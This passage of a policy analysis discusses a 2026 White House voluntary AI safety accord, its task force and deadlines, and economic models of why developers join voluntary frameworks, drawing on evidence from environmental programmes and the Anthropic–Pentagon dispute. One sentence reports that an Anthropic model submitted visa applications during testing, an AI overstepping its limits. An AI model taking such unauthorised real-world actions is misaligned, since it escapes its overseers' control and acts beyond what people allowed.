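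The accord could also become a basis for legislation, a possibility the signatories leave open. Lawmakers could convert each layer into a legal duty fairly easily, and they would have some experience of how the measures work, but only if the companies share what they learn. Duball notes that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

### The case against it

Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told NPR that voluntary measures of this kind could not work. He thinks the risks can be reduced only through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, who he says make unsafe decisions while the public bears the consequences. The race is also the accord's biggest omission. Several company leaders, Amodei above all, had been calling for slower development before the lunch, but nothing in the text affects the pace.

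Duball reports that the White House also announced no enforcement mechanism for the accord. Trump told reporters that he had seen "tremendous self-policing" and that it was very hard for someone from outside to get into such complex models. That is an odd defence of an accord that requires outside auditors to get into them. If he is right about the difficulty, the audits will not be worth much; otherwise, government inspectors could do similar work.

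Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency most likely to have the power to act if a developer breaks a safety promise.

Critics can also point to the drafting history. Companies that write their own obligations know which ones will cost them little, and the vaguest words in the accord ("robust", "empower", "independent", "as intended") would be expensive to comply with if they were defined strictly. This does not prove that Zuckerberg chose them to protect Meta, since anyone trying to get half a dozen rivals to agree within days would probably have used similar words.

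Supporters could answer Pascal that companies already face some liability, though they face it whether or not they sign. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face break-in, and a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The accord might even make these risks slightly worse for signatories, because a written audit that identifies a fault could help someone sue a company that didn't fix it.

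### The task force and the December deadlines

Within a week, the accord had something like a supervisor, though not a regulator. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Trump had left the commission out of his list, but its chairman now helps lead the task force. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and is partly meant to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

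An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, a State Department spokesman said, and this prompted the task force's first action, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. By mid-October the task force had told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The accord does not require developers to report incidents, so officials were already asking for more than the companies had agreed to.

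The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days end in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

On 3 December, its leaders met representatives of the six signatories, and the companies accepted dates for the accord's main promises. The dates come from a White House statement, which Stan and The Jerusalem Post both reported.

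| Date | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for its safety controls | How detailed the roadmap must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether companies will share any common minimum |
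| 31 January 2027 | Try to have its independent directors meet and check whether it is keeping its promises | What happens if they do not meet |

Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), suggested that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. It does, because outsiders can check a promise more easily when it has a date. The companies also accepted the deadlines after signing, when refusing would have been more embarrassing than declining to sign in September.

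The "minimum standards" reported in some headlines are minimum *internal* standards, which seems to mean that each company writes its own. The dates are also less demanding than they look. An auditor hired on 31 December may have to wait a month for the standards it is meant to check. The board committees could meet to review compliance on 31 January, before any auditor has reported, and the companies have promised only to "aim" for that meeting.

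As of early December, agreeing on these dates is the main step the signatories are known to have taken together under the accord. The roadmaps will be the first public evidence of what each signatory intends, because they are the only item on the list that a company has to announce. A missing roadmap would show that a signatory had missed the deadline, but one that has said nothing about an auditor in January could have hired one privately.

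## Working out whether joining pays

Signing the White House accord cost its six signatories little, whereas a developer that hands a model to officials under the August framework might launch it weeks later than planned. What a company gets in return is mostly trouble avoided, such as a law that Congress never passes or an order that the Commerce Department never sends. One rule covers both sides of the choice. Joining pays if

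**B + (p0 − p1) × S > C**

- B is the direct benefit of joining, whatever the government does next. An example is a dangerous flaw that official testers find before customers do.
- p0 is the chance that the government restricts the developer's models if it stays out, and p1 is the chance if it joins. The difference between them is the protection that joining buys.
- S is the loss from a restriction.
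- C is the cost of joining, which includes delay, disclosure and the risk of leaks.

Only changes that result from joining count. If a company would have hired an outside auditor anyway, the auditor's fee is not part of C. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) likewise start their model of a polluting firm after the firm has taken every environmental step that pays for itself.

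### A worked example in days of sales

The figures that follow are an illustration, not an estimate for any real company. Suppose a restriction would keep a new model off the market for 19 days, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026, and joining delays its launch by 5 days. Leave out B for now. Joining then pays only if

(p0 − p1) × 19 > 5, so p0 − p1 > 5/19, or about 26 percentage points.

A developer that puts its risk at 40% would need joining to bring it below 14%, a cut of about 26 points. One that puts its risk at 20% should not join for protection, because even perfect protection would cut the risk by only 20 points. If joining takes the full 30 days, the required cut rises to 30/19, or 158 points, which is impossible.

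Counting in days avoids guessing how much the new model would earn. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which comes to about $183 million a day, or $3.5 billion over 19 days. But that figure covers everything Anthropic sells, and its older models stayed available during the June withdrawal (Fortune, 2026). A delayed launch also postpones only the new model's sales, so S and C are in the same unit.

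The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | S (days) | C (days) | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 19 | 5 | 26 points |
| Review delays launch by the full 30 days | 19 | 30 | Impossible |
| 20 of the 30 days overlap with launch preparation | 19 | 10 | 53 points |
| Customers who never return cost another 20 days | 39 | 5 | 13 points |
| A rival launches first and takes 10 days' worth of sales | 19 | 15 | 79 points |
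| Full 30-day delay, but with the lasting loss of customers | 39 | 30 | 77 points |

The most important factor is probably how much of the review overlaps with the developer's own launch preparation. In the weeks before a launch, a developer writes documentation, sets up servers and briefs customers, all of which it can do while officials test the model. With a 30-day review, protection alone could justify joining only if more than 11 of the days overlap. When David Sacks said companies could comply without delaying releases, he was in effect assuming that all 30 would. Officials prefer to test nearly finished versions, which reduces the overlap because the developer has less preparation left to do by then.

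Joining is more attractive when the losses from staying out would last. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since the two fell out over military uses. That dispute was separate from the voluntary frameworks, and a customer that has quarrelled with its supplier is not typical. Still, a very large customer moved most of its work within months, and the department said it would no longer depend on a single provider.

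A rival's launch has the opposite effect, but only if the rival stays out of the framework. If both companies submit their models, both wait and much of the extra cost disappears, so C depends partly on who else joins.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but each one increased their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

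Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They responded much more to their opponents. In the fullest statistical model, which covered 338 people, an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by more than 80%. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These results are suggestive at best, because the researchers looked for the patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and the participants were not running companies. But the results fit the worry that one developer's early launch makes others less willing to wait.

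### A developer's costs and benefits

The same company can reach different answers for the two 2026 frameworks, because different items enter the rule.

| Item | Term | August framework | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later launch | C | Up to 30 days of government access before partners get the model | None |
| Disclosure and leaks | C | Officials hold an unreleased model | An auditor sees internal controls |
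| Staff time and fees | C | Preparing models for testers, obtaining clearances | Internal team, auditor, board committee |
| Less say over early customers | C | Government helps choose trusted partners | None |
| Faults found early | B | Testers may have classified knowledge | Auditor may find weak controls |
| Reputation | B | Small if nobody knows who took part | A public signature beside the president's |
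| Protection from restriction | p0 − p1 | Possible, but not promised | Possible, but not promised |

Joining helps a company's reputation only if the people it wants to impress can see that it joined. The August framework has no public list of participants, which is a disadvantage.

Investors care about both the benefits and the drawbacks of joining. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that government restrictions could bring "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors, however a dispute ended (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). This is a reason to join any framework that would make restrictions less likely. But Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which suggests that Anthropic expects investors to dislike such sacrifices.

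The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated the damage from the June withdrawal. Once the restrictions had ended, its pessimistic forecast of Anthropic's value rose from about $627 billion towards $720 billion, while its median forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. It judged that between half and three-quarters of the damage to the pessimistic case had been undone. These figures come from one forecaster's model, but they suggest that, for investors, S consists mainly of bad outcomes becoming worse, and that part of the loss outlasts the restrictions.

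There is little evidence on how staff would react. Anthropic lists employees among the people whose opinion of the company could suffer, but that is a lawyer's warning and doesn't show how many would leave. Some staff would welcome outside testing, while others might object to handing models to intelligence agencies.

Legal liability may add to C, since an audit's findings could help someone sue the developer. But a developer that passed an independent test might find it easier to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care. The size of either effect will depend on cases that courts have not yet decided.

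Antitrust risk depends on whether companies act separately or together. A developer that decides on its own to give the government a model faces little risk. Rivals that agree to delay releases are restricting supply, and a good motive may not protect them. The regular meetings under the White House accord are safer as long as the companies discuss testing methods and not prices or launch dates. The risk of acting together could be one reason, though probably a minor one, why nothing in the accord affects the pace of development.

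Large developers may also have a less admirable reason to join, which is to protect themselves from competition. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, mention critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. A framework that newcomers find expensive to follow would also protect incumbents, though on a smaller scale, and for an incumbent that protection counts towards B.

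### One company facing a possible law

Economists have worked out a theory of voluntary agreements to cut pollution. Segerson and Miceli studied a regulator bargaining with a polluter when both know that a law might follow if they fail to agree, first in the working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and then in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). They found that with a single firm, some agreement always leaves both sides better off. A higher chance of legislation generally makes the firm agree to cut more pollution.

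Fleckinger and Glachant write out the firm's side of the bargain. A firm that has not yet done anything voluntarily accepts an agreement if

cost of the agreement ≤ p × cost of the law,

where p is the chance that the law passes. This is the decision rule above with B set to zero and p1 set to zero.

Even a small chance of legislation can persuade a firm to accept a voluntary agreement. Suppose the cost of a measure rises with the square of its strictness, so that a rule twice as strict costs four times as much. If a law has a one-in-four chance of passing, the firm will accept an agreement up to half as strict, because the agreement would cost a quarter as much as the law. With a 1% chance, it will accept one up to a tenth as strict. The regulator also gains, because it gets a modest improvement for certain and avoids the effort of legislating.

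Of the model's assumptions, setting p1 to zero fits American AI policy worst. In a traditional voluntary agreement, the regulator promises not to legislate if the firm cooperates. Neither the June order nor the White House accord contains such a promise. A developer that joins either framework therefore gets less protection than the polluter in the model, and should be willing to do less in return.

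Companies can also act before anyone asks them to. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that because campaigning for a law takes money and time, people who want one may decide the remaining gain isn't worth a campaign if the industry improves its conduct enough. They tested this on releases of toxic chemicals and found that firms cut them more where membership of conservation groups, their measure of the threat of regulation, was higher.

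Many scholars take this to mean that voluntary measures work best under a strong threat, a view that Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, reviews. But Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, showed that a greater chance of regulation can also reduce voluntary action. In their model, an industry that wants to prevent a campaign has to reach a voluntary level of

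V = M − k/φ,

where M is the level a law would require, k is what the campaign would cost the group behind it, and φ is the chance that the bill passes once proposed. The industry's costs rise with the square of the level.

This example sets M at 50 and k at 3, numbers chosen only to show the pattern. If the bill has a 7% chance of passing, a voluntary level of about 7 is enough to prevent the campaign. That costs little, so the industry volunteers. At 50%, the level would need to be 44, which costs more than taking an even chance on the law, so the industry waits. At 90%, it would need to be about 47, but the law would otherwise almost certainly require 50, so the industry volunteers again. A government that raised the chance of legislation from low to middling could therefore see companies stop volunteering for a while.

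Companies can influence the chance of legislation, which Segerson and Miceli treat as fixed. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, when a firm has already improved somewhat, the regulator has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into getting one passed. The firm can use this to obtain a weaker agreement later, and society ends up worse off than if the firm had waited to negotiate. The White House accord resembles this case, since Zuckerberg drafted it and the administration could then point to it in response to calls for regulation, though that may not have been his purpose.

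Lobbying is another way to lower the risk. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, Glachant (2003) models the chance of a law as partly dependent on lobbying. This gives a developer a third option besides joining and staying out. In the starting example, a company that can lobby its risk down from 40% to 20% no longer has enough to gain from joining. Zuckerberg's reported lobbying against the May draft fits this option.

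### Free-riding and why some companies join anyway

Once several companies face the same threat, each would prefer the others to deal with it. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants the total down from 20 to 16 and will tax both firms if they do not get there voluntarily. Two participants would share the reduction, while a single participant would have to make all of it. The profits are:

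| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 joins | 96 each | Firm 1: 84, Firm 2: 100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | Firm 1: 100, Firm 2: 84 | 64 each |

If Firm 2 joins, Firm 1 does better by staying out, with a payoff of 100 instead of 96. If Firm 2 stays out, Firm 1 does better by joining, with a payoff of 84 instead of 64. So exactly one firm joins, and the other free-rides. The industry still meets the target, but at a higher cost than if both firms had shared the work.

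A stricter target can prevent an agreement. With a target of 12 units, a firm that joins alone earns 36, the same as under the tax, so it gains nothing by meeting the target for both firms. One firm may still join, but it is equally possible that neither does. Dawson and Segerson extend the model to many firms and find that a subgroup joins and meets the target while the rest free-ride.

AI frameworks differ in that each developer submits its own models and cannot do a rival's share of the testing, but the decision rule still leads to free-riding. Suppose five identical developers each face a 50% chance of a law that would cost them 19 days of sales. Joining costs 5 days of sales, and each developer that joins lowers the chance of the law by 10 percentage points for everyone. Joining therefore saves a developer an expected 1.9 days, which is less than it costs, so all five stay out. If all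 five joined, the law would not pass, and each would save an expected 9.5 days at a cost of 5, leaving them all better off.

Suppose the officials are satisfied only once three developers have joined. If two have already joined, the third gives up 5 days to gain 9.5, so it joins. None of the three wants to leave, because leaving would bring the threat back for it as well, so a small group can sustain a framework without any altruism. The fourth and fifth developers stay out and are protected without giving up any days.

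The group will probably consist of large companies. Officials worried about the most capable models probably won't feel reassured if OpenAI or Anthropic is missing, so each company can expect its own decision to matter. Large developers also have more sales to lose, while some costs, such as obtaining clearances or setting up an internal team, do not grow in proportion to sales. All firms in Dawson and Segerson's model are the same size, so this argument goes beyond it, but they quote a European Environment Agency survey that found a lot of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms in agreements made through trade associations.

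The group can also fail to form. In the three-company example, one signature changes nothing if nobody else has joined, so everyone may keep waiting. Signing together solves this problem. Zuckerberg's draft circulated before the White House lunch, so each leader had some idea of who else would sign. A company that submits models to a confidential framework has no such assurance about its rivals.

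A developer can free-ride on others' cooperation with the government only when the threat is to the whole industry, as with legislation. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, other developers' cooperation did not protect Anthropic. A company that fears an order aimed at itself has to secure its own protection. Microsoft could be free-riding by staying out of the accord if it was thinking about legislation, but staying out would make less sense if it feared being singled out.

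Getting everyone to join usually means weakening the text. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) finds that when a regulator negotiates with several firms, the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the outcome. That would help explain the accord's vague wording.

Free-riding can continue after everyone has signed, because a company can break its promise and still benefit if the others keep theirs. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how this could spread, because once one AI company weakens its safety standards, the market gives the others an incentive to follow. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) uses a mathematical model of an AI race and finds that voluntary commitments lead to good outcomes when other companies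 or an institution punish those who break them, but the accord includes no such punishment.

A more hopeful possibility is that companies restrain themselves out of fear of a shared disaster. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed, slower rate. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low, but when it is high, the leader pauses until safety research catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

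Restraint becomes harder in their model when a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because it can build a lead before its rival reacts. Under the August framework, testing before release informs the government about the AI model but doesn't inform rivals. It would help companies trust one another only if officials told them something about the results.

### Where the rule is weakest

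Nobody knows p0 or p1, because the federal government has so rarely forced a developer to withdraw a model that past cases don't give a useful average. The rule is therefore most useful for calculating how much joining would have to reduce the risk, and then judging whether a reduction that large is plausible. A reduction of 26 percentage points is already a lot to expect from a framework that guarantees no protection.

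Joining could raise the risk, because officials who test a model may discover an ability that alarms them and that they would otherwise have learned about only after release. Officials might have asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 even without a preview, but a developer cannot assume that p1 is lower than p0.

Uncertainty does not always discourage companies. Lyon and Maxwell also consider an industry that doesn't know how much a campaign would cost its opponents. If the range of possible costs is narrow, the industry does enough to deter even the most determined opponent. A nervous developer might likewise join a framework as insurance, without a clear idea of the odds.

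Politics is harder to include in this calculation, because testing a company's models may do little to protect it if officials restrict it for its views. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its position on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models even though the company already had a testing agreement.

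Leaders also have their own aims. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's prospectus lists its chief executive's reputation among its risks, so investors have reason to care about what Dario Amodei says and signs. They may have little power over it, however. Mowshowitz concludes that a special class of share will let the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and Zuckerberg has similar power at Meta. Anthropic's founders or Zuckerberg could join a framework out of conviction, or refuse one, at the shareholders' expense.

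An analyst could count a leader's convictions as part of B. But if the analyst raises B whenever a company joins and lowers it whenever a company refuses, the rule will fit any decision and so can't predict one. Anyone using the rule for a forecast should write down a value for B before the company decides.

Companies also make some of these decisions too quickly for careful estimates. Anthropic launched the two models on 9 June and received the Commerce Department's demand at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Oninvest. It disabled them that evening. The White House accord also took only days to reach. With so little time, executives probably rely on their lawyers' first impressions and on what their rivals are doing. In the race experiment, an opponent's safe choice made players more likely to switch to safe development, so the first companies to join a framework may influence the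 others more than the size of the threat does.

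## Who joined voluntary programmes in other industries

There are fewer than ten frontier developers, too few for a statistical test of what makes companies join. Voluntary environmental programmes offer much more evidence. Hundreds of American companies have joined them since around 1990, and the law requires large factories to report their toxic releases, so researchers can check what members did after joining.

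Three programmes have attracted detailed studies:

- 33/50, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1991. It aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, counting from 1988. About 1,300 companies joined.
- Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It contains more than 100 management practices but no emission limits. Every member of the association has to adopt it.
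- Climate Challenge, under which electric utilities promised the Department of Energy that they would limit greenhouse gases by 2000. The utilities' trade associations wanted to show that regulation was unnecessary. Companies signed 124 agreements.

None of the three fined a company for staying out or for breaking its promises. The chemical association could expel members, but it had never done so over Responsible Care when King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

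### Which companies joined

In Resources for the Future's *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, the economists Seema Arora and Timothy Cason compared the 1,100 companies that had joined 33/50 by then with about 6,000 that had not. Companies were more likely to join if they had more employees or released more of the 17 chemicals. Profitability made no significant difference.

In *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?*, Arora and Cason (1996) found that participation was also higher in industries that spent heavily on advertising, which they used as a measure of contact with consumers. They concluded that public recognition was key to making such programmes more successful.

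The EPA's efforts seem to have mattered too. It consulted extensively with the 555 companies it invited first, and at one point as many as 60% of them were taking part. Of the roughly 6,000 companies it invited later, fewer than 15% joined. Part of this gap is probably because the EPA invited large polluters first.

King and Lenox had data on about 1,500 chemical firms and 3,606 of their facilities from 1987 to 1996. They measured how well known each firm was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. Firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care in 1990 if they were large, were well known, concentrated on chemicals, or polluted more than their size and line of business would predict.

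*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) compared 62 utilities that joined Climate Challenge at its launch ceremony in March 1995, 21 that joined later and 49 that never did. It measured political pressure mainly by how often the members of Congress from a utility's state voted for environmental measures.

| Predictor | 33/50 | Responsible Care | Climate Challenge |
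|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Larger companies joined more | Larger companies joined more | Larger companies joined more |
| Visibility | Industries that advertised more joined more | Well-known companies joined more | Leading sellers in a state joined early |
| Past record | Companies with the largest releases joined more | Companies dirtier than their peers joined more | Companies that had invested in pollution control joined early; those that had invested least joined late |
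| Political pressure | Mixed results | Not measured | Companies under more pressure joined early |
| Trade association | Industries with strong associations joined more | Members had to join | Members joined early |

A company's past record is the least consistent predictor of whether it joined, perhaps because clean and dirty companies had different reasons to join. A utility that had already cut its emissions could put the cuts on record and hope for credit under a later law. A chemical firm with a poor record could look more like its cleaner competitors and, after an accident, cite its membership as evidence that it had not been careless. A developer's safety record may therefore be a poor guide to whether it will join a framework.

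### The selection problem

Companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways that also affect their later conduct. A simple comparison mixes two things:

**members' improvement − non-members' improvement = effect of joining + gap that would have existed anyway**

Suppose members cut their emissions by 40% and non-members by 30%. If the members were already on course for a 38% cut before they joined, joining contributed 2 percentage points, not 10.

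Simply comparing participants with non-participants can be misleading, as the figures for 33/50 show. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, report that between 1991 and 1995, the 1,287 participants for which they had EPA data cut their releases by 41.8%, against 30.4% for 6,143 non-participants. But among the publicly traded companies in their main sample, participants cut releases by 42.4% and non-participants by 43.6%. Most of the apparent benefit may have come from comparing large listed companies with smaller ones.

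Counting reductions from 1988 also made the programme look more effective than it was. By Arora and Cason's figures, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 16% between 1988 and 1990, before the EPA invited any companies to join. That was nearly half of the first target.

Researchers have tried several ways around the selection problem. In one, they first estimate how likely each company was to join, based on factors such as its size and record, and then use that estimate in place of its actual decision when they explain its emissions. This requires a factor that affects emissions only by affecting whether a company joins. Delmas and Montes-Sancho rely partly on state politics. That choice is open to doubt because a state with green politicians may also push its utilities to cut emissions directly, although the study controls for two relevant state policies.

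King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time. This controls for lasting differences between firms, such as careful management, but it can measure the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period. There were few such firms, since membership rose only from 130 to 160 between 1990 and 1996.

Vidovic and Khanna instead compared factories within companies that had joined. The EPA counted a company as a participant if even one of its factories took part, so a factory that made its own commitment gained little extra publicity. Of 2,034 factories, 126 made their own commitments.

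### What joining changed

The first major study of 33/50 was favourable. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, looked at the chemical industry, controlled for selection and found that participants reduced their releases more than non-participants. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, then examined 19 industry groups and attributed the decline to a trend that was independent of the programme. (The two Khannas are different people.)

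The 2011 study of factories found no effect either. Releases fell by 46.3% at the factories that made commitments and by 42.8% at the others, and the difference was not significant once the model allowed for selection and earlier emissions. This is weaker evidence against the programme than it looks, because comparing those factories would miss the improvement if a company's promise led it to clean up all of them. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) included the factories of companies that had stayed out, and found that participating factories did cut their releases faster.

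Participants were also 38% more likely than non-participants to adopt practices that prevent pollution, according to *Inducing Pollution Prevention Adoption*. But *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* followed about 12,000 plants until 2013 and found that, after the programme ended, participants still stood out for recycling, recovering and treating pollution, but no longer for reducing it at its source.

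The results for Responsible Care were worse. King and Lenox weighted each facility's releases by toxicity and found that members improved more slowly than non-members. When they compared firms with themselves over time, the difference was no longer significant, so they caution against concluding that the programme did harm. They are more confident that it did not make members improve faster.

After 1989, members kept improving at about their earlier pace while non-members began to improve faster, possibly because the programme drew attention to companies outside it. Arora and Cason noticed that non-participants in 33/50 also made larger cuts in the target chemicals after the launch. If a programme influences outsiders, comparing them with members will understate its effect. But a general trend towards cleaner production would produce the same pattern.

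Comparisons across programmes point to small effects. In *Reality Check*, Morgenstern and Pizer (2007) collected case studies of seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, including 33/50. Most had positive results, but the gains were small compared with existing trends and forces such as higher energy prices, and could run out once companies had made the easy improvements. Nicole Darnall and a colleague pooled nine earlier studies and found that participants did worse than non-participants, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). Darnall suggested that non-participants may have set themselves stronger goals.

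The case that voluntary programmes without penalties greatly change how their members behave is therefore weak. Such programmes may still spread useful practices, and some companies do more than others.

### Early and late joiners

Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that early joiners of Climate Challenge reduced their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than non-participants. Late joiners did not, and neither did participants as a whole. The study puts the reduction at 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all participants. The emission levels it gives as an example imply a much bigger fall, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

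Utilities that joined late had less to lose by doing nothing after they joined. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants had promised almost half the cuts the United States had pledged at the 1992 world environmental summit. A utility that joined after that could assume the programme would look successful whatever it did. It could also escape criticism with little effort. Nine months after the launch ceremony, a campaign group had put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

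The early joiners had also spent more than a year negotiating the rules with the government. Their better performance might be due more to that involvement, or to the investments they had already made, than to when they signed. These explanations are hard to separate with only 21 late joiners in the sample.

The firms that joined Responsible Care after 1990 resembled its founding members, and King and Lenox found no significant change in their performance after they joined.

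### What applies to AI developers

Size and visibility probably matter in AI too, but they do not help predict which frontier developers will join, because nearly all of them are large and famous. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the biggest companies in the world, did not sign the White House accord. Size and visibility are more useful for predicting what smaller developers will do, and those developers will probably join less often.

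Officials can give companies personal attention more easily in AI than they could in the EPA's 33/50 programme, because there are few enough frontier developers for the White House to phone them all in an afternoon. But at least 40% of the companies to which the EPA gave the most personal attention did not join 33/50.

Trade associations have mattered less so far because none has made the White House accord a condition of membership. That could change if the industry's reputation worsens. Jennifer Nash observes that associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

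Evidence from 33/50, the EPA's voluntary programme, gives a developer little reason to expect that joining will protect it from restrictions. Arora and Cason looked at 23 companies that the EPA fined in 1993 under a law on toxic substances. The eight that participated in 33/50 received the highest fines. The sample is small, and large companies may commit larger violations, but there is no sign here that the EPA was lenient with participants.

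The small number of frontier AI developers could make a framework stronger. Delmas and Montes-Sancho point out that a company risks censure or retaliation if it stays out of a small group, but faces few social consequences if it stays out of a large one. King and Lenox cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up to regulate themselves, as a programme that reportedly did much to reduce the risk of accidents. It had few members, and regulation limited the competition between them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a plant to shut down after the institute shared one of its assessments. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely, and no comparable regulator backs the accord.

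Outside checks are easier to copy. Andrew King concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline their members through campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. By 2002 the chemical industry had added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The accord's outside auditors could check compliance in a similar way if they had clear standards to apply.

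Secrecy makes the environmental evidence harder to apply to AI. Researchers could evaluate 33/50 because factories were legally required to publish their releases, but the August framework's text and participants are secret, partly because the models it covers could be used in cyberattacks. Secrecy also limits the public recognition that seems to have drawn companies to 33/50. Developers may still care about their reputation with officials or have patriotic reasons to help, but studies of factory emissions do not measure these motives.

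The other difference is the pace of change. A factory emits much the same chemicals every year, so researchers can compare it with its own past. A frontier developer may release several models in a year, each with new abilities and risks, and there is no agreed unit of safety for comparing them. A company's good conduct with one model is also weaker evidence about its conduct with the next.

The finding on early joiners needs similar care. All six signatories of the accord joined at the start, but they agreed on the text within days, which took much less commitment than a year of negotiation. Companies that join after the first deadlines would be more like the late joiners in Climate Challenge, because they could share the accord's record without having contributed to it. The 2023 commitments are a more direct comparison, because companies joined in three waves and Wang and colleagues scored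 all of the companies.

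## How government pressure affects a voluntary choice

No company lost a product for staying out of 33/50 or Climate Challenge. Frontier developers faced much more direct pressure in 2026. On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed an order that described early access to models as voluntary, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its best model at officials' request. Many observers concluded that developers no longer had a real choice.

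### The Pentagon dispute

By then, Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department over how the military could use Claude. It had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that it would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

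Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday in February to agree. When it didn't, he wrote on social media that military contractors could not do any business with it, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology (Venable, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026). On 4 March Anthropic received two letters that labelled it a supply chain risk, each under a different procurement law. It challenged them in separate courts (Wiley Rein, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*).

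In August a federal judge in California found one of the two designations of Anthropic to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that keeping Claude in military systems posed a national security risk of the kind the law covers.

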